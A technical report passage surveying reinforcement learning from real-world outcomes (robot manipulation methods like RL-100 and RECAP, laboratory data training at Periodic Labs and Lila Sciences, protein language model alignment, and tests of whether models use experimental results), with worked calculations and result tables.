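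A policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrators. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *RL-100* that people tend to move slowly and cautiously when they steer a robot remotely. Small errors can also take the robot into situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes further errors. Reinforcement learning can correct these errors because it trains on the robot's own attempts.

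### Resets, repairs and supervision

Training on a real robot takes a lot of human labour. After each attempt, someone has to reset the scene, for example by crumpling a towel again, refilling a cup or fetching another orange. In most of Lei and colleagues' tasks, a supervisor also watched the robot and pressed a key to record a success. Amin and colleagues likewise relied on people to reset the scene, judge the attempts and correct the robot.

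Mistakes can break equipment too. In one of Lei and colleagues' tasks, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a slot, and inserting it the wrong way round could break the tool on the end of the arm. For safety reasons, they did not test their fastest type of policy on removing squeezed oranges from a juicer. They name resets and recovery from failures as remaining bottlenecks, and suggest training robots to reset their own tasks.

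### Practising in simulation

A simulator avoids most of these problems and can run many copies of a task at once. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) trains a vision-language-action model in simulation, using a variant of GRPO and a reward for the final outcome. After learning to imitate one demonstration per task, the model succeeded 17.3 percent of the time on a set of simulated tasks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.7 percent, compared with 86.5 percent for imitating the full set of demonstrations.

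The policy also found movements that the demonstrations didn't contain. When the task was to move a can to a pot, it learned to push the can instead of grasping it. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites other experiments in which reinforcement learning beat imitation in unfamiliar surroundings and with unfamiliar objects.

Transferring a policy to a real robot is harder, because the simulator's images, friction and contact forces differ from the real ones, and the policy may depend on details that exist only in the simulator. The researchers report that SimpleVLA-RL also beat imitation on real robots. This is good evidence that skills can transfer, but the policy was trained in simulation, so it doesn't show how well a model can learn from real outcomes. Still, *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulation as an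 effective way to improve these models with fewer extra demonstrations, and uses PPO for the updates.

### Correcting a robot while it practises

HIL-SERL, a 2024 method, trains a policy directly on a real robot. A person watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake, and the policy learns from both these corrections and its own attempts. According to Lei and colleagues, HIL-SERL reached perfect success rates on a range of tasks, including some that required two arms. But the tasks were short, and the researchers limited the robot's movements, for example by restricting how far its wrist could turn. Such limits make practice safer and faster, but they hinder tasks such as pouring.

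HIL-SERL did much worse on laboratory work in *Keyframe-Guided Structured Rewards for Reinforcement Learning in Long-Horizon Laboratory Robotics* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, March 2026). Its success rate was close to zero on all four tasks: taking the lid off a petri dish, loading a tube into a centrifuge, attaching a pipette tip, and transferring liquid from a tube to a dish. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of finding a successful sequence of precise movements without guidance along the way.

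Their own method uses demonstrations to create rewards for intermediate stages. A network converts each camera image into a list of numbers, and the software finds moments when these numbers change abruptly, such as when a pipette enters a tube or draws up liquid. It keeps six of these moments and adds other frames to make a sequence of eight. A second model learns to predict such a sequence from the instruction and the first images of a new attempt. The robot receives a reward whenever its current view is similar enough to the next target in the sequence.

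Later stages earn more. The reward for stage n is

r_n = r_1 × 1.3^(n−1)

and the eight rewards add up to 10, so the first is worth about 0.42 and the last about 2.63. Each time step costs 0.05. A policy can't raise its score by repeating an easy stage, because each target pays only once, and it can't collect a later reward before the earlier ones.

Qiu and colleagues used these rewards to train Octo, a vision-language-action model, for 40 to 60 minutes. They compared this method with HIL-ConRFT, which used the same model and the same kind of human corrections but gave a positive reward only at the end of a successful attempt. They also compared it with HG-DAgger, which learned from human corrections by imitation alone.

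| Task | Stage rewards | HIL-ConRFT | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove petri dish lid | 100% | 50% | 70% | 0% |
| Load centrifuge tube | 50% | 40% | 50% | 0% |
| Transfer liquid | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Attach pipette tip | 80% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 82% | 47% | 42% | 0% |

Nearly two-thirds of the gap between stage rewards and HIL-ConRFT comes from liquid transfer. On the other three tasks, stage rewards averaged 77 percent and HIL-ConRFT 60 percent, though HIL-ConRFT was slightly better at attaching pipette tips. Liquid transfer has a strict order of steps, and policies without stage rewards often skipped some of them and hit the wall of the tube. The study doesn't report the number of training episodes or test attempts. The success rates for each task are all multiples of 10 percent, so there may have been as few as ten tests per task, and the smaller differences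 could easily be due to chance.

The robot needed many corrections at first but almost none by the end of training, though people still had to reset the equipment. Reflections and transparent objects can also make image comparison less reliable, which is a concern in a laboratory full of glass and plastic.

### How RECAP learns from recorded attempts

Physical Intelligence trained π∗0.6 with a method called RECAP, which collects a batch of attempts before it updates the model. After the pre-training on demonstrations, RECAP has five steps for each task:

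1. Train the policy to imitate demonstrations of the task.
2. Run the policy on real robots. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
3. Train a value function on all the data for the task so far. It looks at the camera images and predicts how many time steps remain until the robot succeeds.
4. Use these predictions to label each action as good or bad.
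5. Train the policy to imitate all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. Then collect another batch or stop.

The reward is −1 for every time step before the last, 0 for a final success and a large negative number for a final failure. In a successful attempt, the value V at any moment is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. The advantage of an action compares the predictions at that moment and 50 steps, or one second, later:

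A = −50 + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 remaining steps, and a second later it predicts 2,900. The robot took 50 steps in that second but got 100 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = +50. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250. A single label for the whole attempt can therefore lead to a different advantage for each second.

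In most tasks, the researchers set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the actions in the robot's own attempts counted as good. These actions are labeled with the text "Advantage: positive" and the rest with "Advantage: negative". Human corrections are always labeled positive. After training, the robot is given the positive label as part of its input, so it chooses the kinds of action that the value function rated highly. RECAP can therefore learn from failed attempts without imitating them.

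This also avoids the problem of weighting stale data. The update doesn't compare an action's probability under the old and new policies, so RECAP can train on demonstrations and attempts from any earlier version. These probabilities are also hard to calculate for π∗0.6, because its second network produces continuous movements by gradually refining random noise. When Amin and colleagues trained the model on the same laundry data with a variant of PPO, they had to keep the updates very small to prevent instability, and the policy barely improved.

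Robot-hours were not reported. The table shows how long the attempts would have taken, excluding resets, if each had used the full time limit of 200 to 600 seconds.

| Task | Attempts | With human corrections | Robot-hours at the time limit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 0 | 33 | Success above 90%; 50% more successes per hour |
| Fold varied laundry | 737 | 287 | 102 | Successes per hour more than doubled; failures about halved |
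| Make a double espresso | 843 | 429 | 47 | Successes per hour more than doubled; failures about halved, with success above 90% |
| Assemble and stack boxes | 1,920 | 720 | 320 | Successes per hour doubled; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Fold one T-shirt with its collar up | About 1,660 | 658 | 92 | 97% success from a position where the earlier policy often failed |

The changes are relative to a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The company also says its robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and assembled boxes for use in a factory.

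The T-shirt and shorts results provide the clearest evidence for reinforcement learning, because nobody corrected the robot during those 600 attempts. The policy already succeeded most of the time, so most of the gain was in speed. The collar result is harder to interpret. The paper says the policy learned without human corrections, but its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections. Box assembly became slower after the first batch of attempts and improved only after the second.

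### A thousand successes in a row

Lei and colleagues reached even higher success rates with RL-100. They used smaller policies that don't take written instructions, and trained a separate one for each task. These policies also generate movements by starting with random numbers and removing noise over several rounds. To allow PPO-style updates, RL-100 treats each round as a choice with a known probability and assigns every round the advantage of the resulting movement.

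The policy first learned by imitation. It then practised on the robot over several rounds, and the researchers updated it on the growing collection of stored attempts. A shorter period of training on fresh attempts then removed most of the remaining failures. In every task except pushing the T-shaped block, the main reward was 1 for success, with small penalties for slow or jerky movements.

| Task | Robot attempts | Hours of attempts | Success after imitation | After stored attempts | After fresh attempts |
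|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 1,584 | 15.5 | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| Bowling | 462 | 4.5 | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| Pour nuts and snacks | 870 | 8.3 | 48% | 92% | 100% |
| Fold a towel | 1,550 | 19.5 | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| Unscrew a nut | 755 | 7.5 | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| Put an orange in a juicer | 1,392 | 23 | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Remove the squeezed orange | 389 | 6.5 | 76% | 86% | 100% |
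| Fold a box | 794 | 12.3 | 48% | 96% | 100% |

The eight policies needed 7,796 attempts over 97 hours, or about 45 seconds per attempt. People spent another 15.5 hours giving 1,004 demonstrations. The total in the paper's main text, below 100 hours, leaves out box folding.

In the final tests, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. But most of the results come from 50 attempts per policy, and a policy that fails 5 percent of the time still has about an 8 percent chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. The evidence is strongest for towel folding, where one policy succeeded 250 times in a row. Lei and colleagues also report that their robot served juice in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

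Without more training, the policies succeeded in 90 percent of tests with some changes, such as pouring water instead of nuts and snacks. Other changes were harder, and the pouring policy succeeded in only 60 percent of tests with a differently shaped container, even after further training.

### Does robotics justify Lambert's pessimism?

Lambert based his pessimism on a comparison with complex robotics, where end-to-end reinforcement learning was not the leading method in June 2025. The later results both support and weaken this argument.

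Reinforcement learning still rarely works on real robots by itself. RECAP and RL-100 both began with imitation, and HIL-SERL failed on the laboratory tasks even with human corrections. On three of those four tasks, giving a reward only at the end worked less well than giving one for each stage. The simple method that succeeded in maths, a policy gradient based on the final score, also did poorly when Physical Intelligence tried a version of it on recorded attempts.

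In these studies, reinforcement learning after imitation clearly beats imitation alone. RECAP updates the whole vision-language-action model, and in the T-shirt and shorts task the only human feedback on its attempts was a label at the end of each one. RL-100 roughly doubled the success rate at box folding with a reward for the finished box. Demonstrations have also prepared robot models well for reinforcement learning, though on a smaller scale than in language models. This bears on Lambert's doubt about whether carefully chosen examples could prepare a language model for large-scale reinforcement learning.

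The robot results provide little evidence about the very long episodes that Lambert had in mind. In Interconnects, he expected episodes of a million or more tokens, while a ten-minute box assembly at 50 time steps a second has 30,000 steps. A movement command isn't equivalent to a token, but a single score covers far fewer decisions in these robot tasks than it would in a complete research project.

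RECAP's results are more encouraging, given Lambert's concern that harder problems allow fewer attempts. It needed two batches of 300 attempts for folding T-shirts and shorts, and one batch of 843 for making espresso. A laboratory that waits three days for results could collect two batches of 300 in six days if it could run all the experiments in each batch in parallel. At Ginkgo's price of $39 per protein test, those 600 tests would cost $23,400. The laboratory could also reuse all its old data, as RECAP does.

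But a laboratory may not be able to learn from so few attempts. The laundry robot already succeeded most of the time before its first batch, and its cameras gave the value function information every second about what was going wrong. Much less can be observed about a reaction in a closed furnace. People can demonstrate known syntheses, but not how to make a material that no one has made. The closest robotic equivalent is finding a better way to do a familiar task. Lei and colleagues' robot pushed 20 blocks into place in the time an expert operator needed for 17, but the expert had already shown it how to push the block.

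## What has training on laboratory results achieved?

In the laboratory equivalent of a robot learning from its own attempts, a language model would propose an experiment, receive the measurement and be trained on the result. Public evidence doesn't yet show a general language model doing all of this. Some projects train a model on measurements that existed before it chose any experiment, while others give it new measurements in its prompt without updating its weights.

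| What the results change | Source of the signal | Public examples | End-to-end training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | New experiments that the model proposed | Lila Sciences says its laboratories supply such rewards, but its benchmarks are internal | Yes, if the final result sets the reward |
| Weights | Measurements recorded earlier | Periodic Labs' X-ray training; a protein model trained on stability data | No |
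| Weights | A predictor trained on measurements | Protein models tuned for function; rBio | No |
| Prompt only | New experiments that the model proposed | OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein project; the lithium halide campaign | No |

Qiu and colleagues trained laboratory robots using new physical attempts, but the rewards were for handling equipment, such as taking the lid off a dish, and did not depend on the result of an experiment.

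### Periodic Labs starts with reading the data

Liam Fedus, who co-created ChatGPT, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led a materials team at Google DeepMind, launched Periodic Labs with $300 million, according to Observer's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist* (2025). Maini quotes the company's slogan, "nature is our RL environment". The company's long-term goal is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than any known. Its first laboratory mixes and heats powders because robots can do this cheaply.

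Fedus explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, summarised in the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心's article *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). Reward models trained on human preferences mostly capture style and intent, and are unreliable for checking whether an answer is correct. That was good enough for a chatbot. Programming agents improved when developers could check their work automatically, and the interviewer added that public code comes with many tests. Most sciences have nothing similar. Published materials data are noisy, and two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Papers leave out most of the choices behind a successful synthesis and rarely report failures.

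Periodic therefore records what each experiment was meant to test, how the staff ran it and what happened. The company once asked scientists to wear cameras in the laboratory, but they disliked this, so it switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

Fedus said that even a small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could interpret. Periodic's first reinforcement learning task was therefore to identify the crystalline compounds, or phases, in a sample from its X-ray diffraction pattern. Agarwal said in his conference talk that Periodic chose this task because experts still do much of the work by hand, which would hold up a laboratory that ran thousands of experiments. Another reason was that the task is "(weakly) verifiable", as he put it on his slides.

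The model receives a pattern, searches databases of known structures and predicts which phases are present. A refinement program then calculates the pattern those phases should produce and compares it with the measured one. The quality of the match is the training signal. This check is weak because the wrong structure can also match well, as the dispute over the A-Lab showed.

This arrangement removes the wait for the furnace, because the model can attempt a recorded pattern as often as the developer likes, as it can a maths question. An update with 16 attempts at each of 32 patterns has 512 attempts but needs only 32 samples. Fei and colleagues' laboratory could heat 32 samples in three cycles, or less than three days, compared with five weeks for 512. Periodic could also reuse the patterns in later updates.

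However, the model gets no reward for choosing a good experiment. Someone else has already decided what to make, and the model would get the same reward for correctly identifying a failed synthesis as for identifying a new superconductor. This is reinforcement learning on laboratory data, which is still far from end-to-end training on laboratory outcomes.

### What the X-ray training showed

Agarwal reported that performance rose with computing power along curves similar to those for maths and code. All the data were real measurements. Researchers have often trained models on simulated patterns because they have had few large sets of experimental ones, and the resulting models can do poorly on real instruments.

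Before training, the best of several answers to each problem was right about 63 percent of the time. During training, the average answer reached that accuracy, and the best answer improved too. Agarwal concluded that the model had learned to solve problems it previously couldn't solve at all.

That conclusion needs more evidence than the rising curve. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1 percent of its attempts. With eight attempts, it has about an 8 percent chance of solving the problem at least once. If training raises its success rate to 10 percent per attempt, that chance rises to 57 percent. On a chart, this looks like a newly solvable problem, although the model could already solve it occasionally. To tell the difference, a developer would have to give the original model hundreds or thousands of attempts at the problems it seemed unable to solve. The Agarwal slides make a more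 careful claim, that training improves "effective coverage of correct solutions under repeated sampling".

The model's initial success rate also matters, because GRPO needs some successes to learn from. A model proposing recipes for an unknown material may have none at first.

Periodic's earlier training runs, which began from a weaker open model, also overtook Kimi K2.6 fairly early. Kimi was then one of the strongest models with publicly available weights, but it had no special training on Periodic's patterns. The comparison shows that a model trained on a task can outperform a more capable general model, which is useful to a laboratory but not very surprising.

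### Periodic Neon

In mid-September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon. According to 机器之心, it has about 1 trillion parameters and was further trained on the company's own laboratory data to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns. Judging by Agarwal's earlier talk, that training probably included reinforcement learning.

Periodic says Neon beats GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The company built the benchmark and reported the result itself, so the result is weak evidence that Neon is better at reading X-ray patterns in general. Every diffractometer has its own noise, background and slight errors in angle. If the test patterns came from the same instruments as the training data, Neon would have an advantage that might disappear in another laboratory.

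An outside group could check this with patterns from other instruments. Researchers already compare phase-identification software on RRUFF, a public collection of data on minerals. Existing tests of language models are less suitable. *OPENXRD* (Vosoughi, Shahnazari and colleagues, 2025) tested 74 models on 217 expert-written questions about X-ray diffraction, with and without a short reference passage. A model could answer such questions well and still misread a pattern with overlapping peaks.

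If Neon's lead holds up elsewhere, it will show that laboratory data can make a model better at analysis. That could be worth a lot of money, since Periodic sells its models to companies that already run such experiments. It would still provide little evidence about whether a model can learn to choose better experiments.

### From analysis to proposals

Agarwal said that Periodic's models were mostly learning to analyse data, and that the next step was to train them to propose experiments. A model might then be rewarded if its recipe produced an interesting material. He expects several kinds of check, and the faster ones are less accurate. A neural network can estimate a result within minutes, a physics simulation takes minutes to hours, and a real synthesis takes many hours.

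*Material Discovery Bench*, from the startup Discovered Materials, suggests how far passing the fast checks is from producing a finished material. Seven models searched for new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which could help cool stacked computer chips. Simulations tested whether each proposed material would be stable and have the required properties.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of 4.0 materials per run that passed the calculations, and Claude Opus 5 found 3.4. But only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's materials had a plausible synthesis route, and none of the other six models' materials did. The startup is still trying to make the materials, so even that one hasn't yet succeeded in the laboratory.

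These models were not trained on the benchmark, and newer ones may do better. The results still suggest a problem with rewarding proposals on simulations alone, because a policy could earn a high score by finding materials that are stable in simulation but that nobody knows how to make. Periodic could use its laboratory to correct this by rewarding only materials that robots produce, though successes would then be much rarer.

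### Lila's ten trillion tokens

Lila Sciences, which works on biology and chemistry as well as materials, makes the larger claim. It says in *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* that programs and tools check its model's work during reinforcement learning, and that its network of laboratories provides "real-world training rewards". If a reward came from an experiment the model had proposed, this would be the missing case in the table above. But the description would also fit a system that learns mostly from software checks and stored measurements.

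Latent Space's interview *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center* reports that Lila Sciences' dataset contains more than 10 trillion scientific reasoning tokens, "all experimentally validated". Web Directions' summary of the interview, also titled *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, describes the tokens as "experimentally verified reasoning traces". A reasoning trace is the text a model writes on its way to a conclusion. Lila's own *Scaling Autonomous Science to Build Scientific Superintelligence* reports reaching trillion-token scale after two years of work in secret.

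Lila almost certainly didn't run a separate experiment for each trace. If an average trace had 10,000 tokens, 10 trillion tokens would make a billion traces. OpenAI and Ginkgo's project produced about 150,000 data points in six months. At that rate, a thousand laboratories would need more than three years to produce a billion data points.

More likely, many traces share one measurement. A developer with 100,000 measurements could write 100 questions about each and collect 100 attempts at each question, which would produce a billion traces without further laboratory work. A trace could then count as validated if its conclusion agrees with a recorded result. Such data could be very useful for training, but readers could infer little about the number of experiments from the number of tokens.

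A correct conclusion doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. Suppose a model has to say whether a change to a molecule made it bind more tightly. It reasons soundly in 20 percent of attempts and is always right when it does. In the other 80 percent it guesses, and is right half the time. If the developer keeps only the traces with correct answers, 60 of every 100 remain, and only 20 of those contain sound reasoning. Far fewer guesses would be right if the questions had numerical answers.

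Lila evaluates its models on internal benchmarks, parts of which it plans to release, according to Web Directions. Outsiders would learn a lot from experimental questions whose results postdate the model's training. They would learn even more from comparing the experiments the model proposed before and after it learned from laboratory rewards.

### Protein language models learn a different language

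The most established use of laboratory data to update a generative model's weights is in protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each of the 20 common kinds has its own letter. A protein language model learns patterns in the sequences of natural proteins, as an ordinary language model learns patterns in text. It can then suggest new sequences or estimate how well a changed amino acid fits with the rest of the sequence.

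A language model trained only on protein sequences can't read a paper, write a protocol or explain a failed experiment, but its complete proposals are very short, which helps reinforcement learning. A protein of 300 amino acids needs about 300 tokens, and an assay measures what that exact sequence does. The proposal includes no searches, tool calls or furnace settings that could also account for the result. Training still has to determine which amino acids mattered, but this is far easier than determining which steps of a research project did.

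Pre-training alone doesn't optimise a model for what a protein designer wants. Evolution favours proteins that help an organism survive, while a company may want an enzyme that tolerates heat. Further training on known examples helps only partly, because it teaches the model to produce typical examples. *Guiding Generative Models for Protein Design* (2025) points out that this doesn't teach it to distinguish better examples from worse ones. If 10 percent of the proteins in a dataset glow brightly, a model that imitates the dataset perfectly will produce bright ones about 10 percent of the time.

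Some users doubt that these models' main strength is generating proteins. Carlin, who designed proteins at Ginkgo, found the models most useful for converting sequences into lists of numbers that researchers can use to compare proteins.

### A million stability measurements

*Aligning Protein Language Models to Stability Preferences using 1M+ Experimental Mutant Effects* trains an existing model, ESM2, on more than a million measurements of protein stability. These average about a thousand for each of 1,000 protein domains, which are parts of proteins that fold by themselves. A domain of 60 amino acids can be changed at a single position in 60 × 19, or 1,140, ways. The data can therefore describe the close variants of each known domain quite thoroughly, although they cover almost none of the possible proteins.

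The training method, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, uses pairs of results. For a better variant w and a worse variant l, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π_0(w)) − log(π(l)/π_0(l))])

Here π is the model in training, π_0 is the original model, β scales the comparison between them, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At first the models are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the more stable variant and halves that of the less stable one, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

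DPO needs no new attempts from the policy, so all the assays can finish before training starts. Training then has no feedback delay and no stale data to reweight, but the model also gets no feedback on whether its own designs would work.

Before this training, larger versions of ESM2 predicted the effects of mutations less accurately than smaller ones. Afterwards, accuracy improved with size, and the model kept its ability to predict protein structure. A designer could use the predicted mutation effects to choose which proteins to make, but that would be a further step and require a new assay.

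### Designing proteins for measured function

Blalock, Seshadri and Romero adapted the method behind ChatGPT more directly in *Functional Alignment of Protein Language Models via Reinforcement Learning with Experimental Feedback*. In ChatGPT's training, people compared answers, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning raised the predicted score. The protein version, RLXF, replaces the human comparisons with laboratory measurements. A predictor trained on measured variants can then score any sequence the protein model generates.

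*Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning*, a fuller account of the method, covers five diverse protein families, in which RLXF produced high-functioning variants more effectively than the pre-trained models did. The range of proteins makes it less likely that the method depends on one convenient assay.

As with LM2LM, the policy may increasingly produce designs that its predictor scores too highly, especially if those designs differ greatly from the variants in the original assay. Researchers therefore still have to make and measure some of the new proteins.

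Laboratory tests of finished designs have given encouraging results. *Guiding Generative Protein Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports proteins that bind to EGFR, a receptor targeted by several cancer drugs, with nanomolar affinity, meaning that they can occupy half of their targets at a concentration of billionths of a mole per litre. Reinforcement learning made the model's sampling more selective, which matters because useful sequences are rare and a model that samples widely seldom finds one with the property a designer needs.

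In these cases, training changed a model's weights to target a property of a physical molecule. This evidence supports training on laboratory results when an action is short, an assay gives a clear number and developers can measure many variants at once. Whether a general language model can learn to plan months of research from such rewards is a much harder question.

### GPT-5 improved a recipe with fixed weights

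The OpenAI and Ginkgo project achieved one of the clearest practical results, and did so without updating any weights. The companies report that the best of the 36,000 mixtures, tested over six rounds, made the protein for $422 per gram, about 40 percent less than the $698 for the best earlier recipe.

People did much of the laboratory work, and between rounds they improved the cell extract and gave GPT-5 more information, so its ability to learn from results can't account for the whole 40 percent. But the project shows that a model can produce a better recipe without being trained on the experiment.

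Training the model's weights would have required an awkward choice between treating each mixture or each plate as an episode. The project would have supplied 36,000 rewards if each mixture were an episode, enough for 70 updates of 512 rewards each, but only about 580 if each plate were, barely more than one update needs. However, rewarding mixtures individually would not reward the skill of planning a plate, where one mixture may be useful mainly as a comparison for the others.

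Changes between rounds would also have made a simple reward misleading. A better cell extract can raise the yield of every mixture, so recipes from later rounds would earn higher rewards even if GPT-5 had learned nothing. GRPO could limit this error by comparing each mixture only with others from the same round, since the better extract would raise the group's average too. It couldn't correct for an extract that helped some recipes more than others.

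Updating the model's weights might have helped little for this one protein. There were only six rounds of proposals, so the model would have had few chances to use what it learned. Training could also have narrowed the range of its proposals too early, as it did in Si and colleagues' experiments. A conventional statistical model can fit the relationship between ingredients and yield with much less compute, and GPT-5's prompt could have included that model's predictions.

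The case for training is stronger after the campaign ends. At 50 tokens per mixture, the full record would take 1.8 million tokens, more than GPT-5 could read at once. Training could store patterns from the whole record in the weights, including failures that a summary would omit. If some of those patterns hold for other proteins, the next project could start with better proposals.

A laboratory could test this by optimising a new protein with three systems: the original model, the original model with a summary of the old results in its prompt, and a model trained on the full record. Each would get the same number of wells and rounds. If the trained model reached a given cost in fewer rounds than the model with the summary, the difference would measure the benefit of changing the weights. With one protein, the outcome could easily be due to luck, so the laboratory would have to repeat the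 comparison on several.

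## Do slow physical tasks teach different things from tests and maths checkers?

A model trained on one protein's results might do better on the next protein only because it has learned more facts about proteins. Laboratory companies hope that running experiments will teach a model the broader skill of doing science, but training on maths and code may already teach the same general skills at a much lower price.

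### Five skills and how to test them

"How to do science" is too vague to measure, but a small example contains several skills that researchers can test. Suppose a chemist thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a new batch of powder is good. A recipe works 90 percent of the time with good powder and 30 percent of the time with contaminated powder. The chemist tries it once, and it fails. The chance that the powder is good should now be

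(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36

The skills include revising a belief this far after a surprise and allowing for measurement error. If the instrument gives the wrong result one time in five, the same reported failure should lower the chance only to 63 percent.

The trial was informative because the two explanations predicted very different results. If the recipe worked 60 percent of the time with good powder and 50 percent with contaminated powder, the chemist would have learned almost nothing from the trial. So choosing an informative experiment is a skill too, and so is knowing when to stop. A second trial with the unreliable instrument raises the chance of deciding correctly about the powder from 63 to 70 percent, so if the right decision is worth $1,000, the trial is worth running only if it costs less than about $69.

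The fifth skill is considering effects that appear weeks later when choosing what to do now. A chemist who leaves a container open today may ruin next month's samples, and will have to remember leaving it open to understand what went wrong.

The last column of the table is a judgement about typical training tasks.

| Skill | A possible test | Do maths and code tasks reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an informative experiment | Offer several experiments and calculate how well each would separate the explanations | Partly: debugging requires it |
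| Revising a belief after a surprise | Shuffle the results and see whether the model's next choices get worse | Partly: a failed test shows that an idea about the code was wrong |
| Allowing for measurement error | Give the same reading with different error rates | Rarely: the checker is almost always right |
| Acting on delayed effects | Compare two situations that look identical at the start, only one of which has the delayed effect | Rarely |
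| Knowing when to stop | Charge for each experiment | Partly: some tasks limit the number of attempts |

If laboratory tasks teach a model something different from tests and maths checkers, the reason must be their content, such as noisy readings, surprising results and decisions with distant consequences. The wait can't teach the model anything, because it receives the result as a number or a line of text whether that took a second or three days.

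### Experience, text and theories that take centuries

The general argument for such tasks is that a model can learn things from acting that it can't learn from reading. A published account describes what happened when someone else made a decision, but it may not show what would have followed from the model's own choice. In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for learning from experience, and *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* cites them as background to its experiments.

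Laboratory companies also point to what published papers leave out, such as most failures. This is a good argument that experiments supply new facts, but a weaker one that they supply new skills, because a model could learn the same facts by reading another laboratory's records. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* does address skill, arguing that research agents can already carry out complex experiments but still struggle to decide which changes are worth trying.

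Lambert writes in Interconnects that it is very unclear whether tasks with sparser feedback have "a notably different character in terms of what they teach the model". He sees a clearer path from verifiable rewards back to human preferences than to these tasks.

Dwarkesh Patel, in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, raises a different objection, that there may be no usable reward for major theories. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun because they couldn't see the yearly shift in the positions of nearby stars that such an orbit would cause. Astronomers first measured this shift in 1838.

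A better theory may also make worse predictions at first. Copernicus's model of 1543 was less accurate than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred one, so astronomers who rewarded only accuracy at the time would have favoured Ptolemy's. Copernicus's model wasn't simpler either. It correctly implied that Venus has phases like the Moon's, but so did Tycho Brahe's rival model, in which the Sun orbits the Earth.

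The same reasoning can also succeed in one case and fail in another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain deviations in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist, and general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. Patel concludes that developers can't easily build a training loop for conceptual breakthroughs, and that science needs people who stick to unpopular ideas for decades.

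One reader of Patel's essay argued that he had gone too far, because much of the most valuable science is biological and experiments in biology can be fairly fast. Another thought the real obstacle was that scientists keep arguing about what should count as success, while reinforcement learning needs a fixed reward. A third described protein folding as an unusually favourable case for AI because folding evolved to be fast, need few resources and be easy to replicate.

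The reply about biology is right for this kind of training, because a laboratory can measure a protein's yield within days without first settling a dispute between theories. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, observes that some tasks take far longer to verify than to propose, and grand theories are an extreme example. Patel's argument implies limits on what laboratory rewards could teach, but not that they would fail to teach the five skills above. His point about stubbornness is more worrying for developers, because Si and colleagues found that rewards for quick success can narrow the range of a model's ideas.

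### Do models use experimental results?

A model that ignores results can't revise its beliefs, however good its first guesses are. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) tested whether models use results by giving them false ones. The task was to find genes that affect a cell's behaviour when switched off. In each of five rounds, the model chose 128 genes and received their measurements from recorded data. In the control condition, the researchers shuffled the measurements so that each gene had another gene's result.

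The shuffling made almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53 genes across five datasets with true results and 54 with shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B found 37 and 39, respectively. Gupta and colleagues concluded that these models relied on prior knowledge of genes and didn't learn from the experiments.

In *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a newer model. They used data from Cell Painting, which stains parts of a cell so that software can measure thousands of features of its appearance. The model had to find genes that changed a given feature when disabled. In each of ten rounds, it chose 100 genes from about 8,000. The study repeated each condition ten times for each of ten features, making 800 experiments in total.

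| Method | Average number of genes found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Conventional statistical optimiser | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with true results | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with true results, more measurements and a list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

Wainrib and colleagues report that the best agent outperformed the version without results by an average of 53.4 percent. The shuffled results are the most convincing evidence that the model acted on what it was shown. On the three features with the fewest genes to find, shuffled results cut discoveries by a quarter to two-fifths compared with no results, because they led the model to the wrong genes.

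The list of hypotheses is a direct attempt to get the model to revise its beliefs. The model wrote down which biological mechanisms might be involved, gave each a confidence level, and marked hypotheses as weakened or abandoned as results came in. The agent with the list found only about two more genes than the simpler agent, and some of that gain may have come from the extra measurements it received for each gene.

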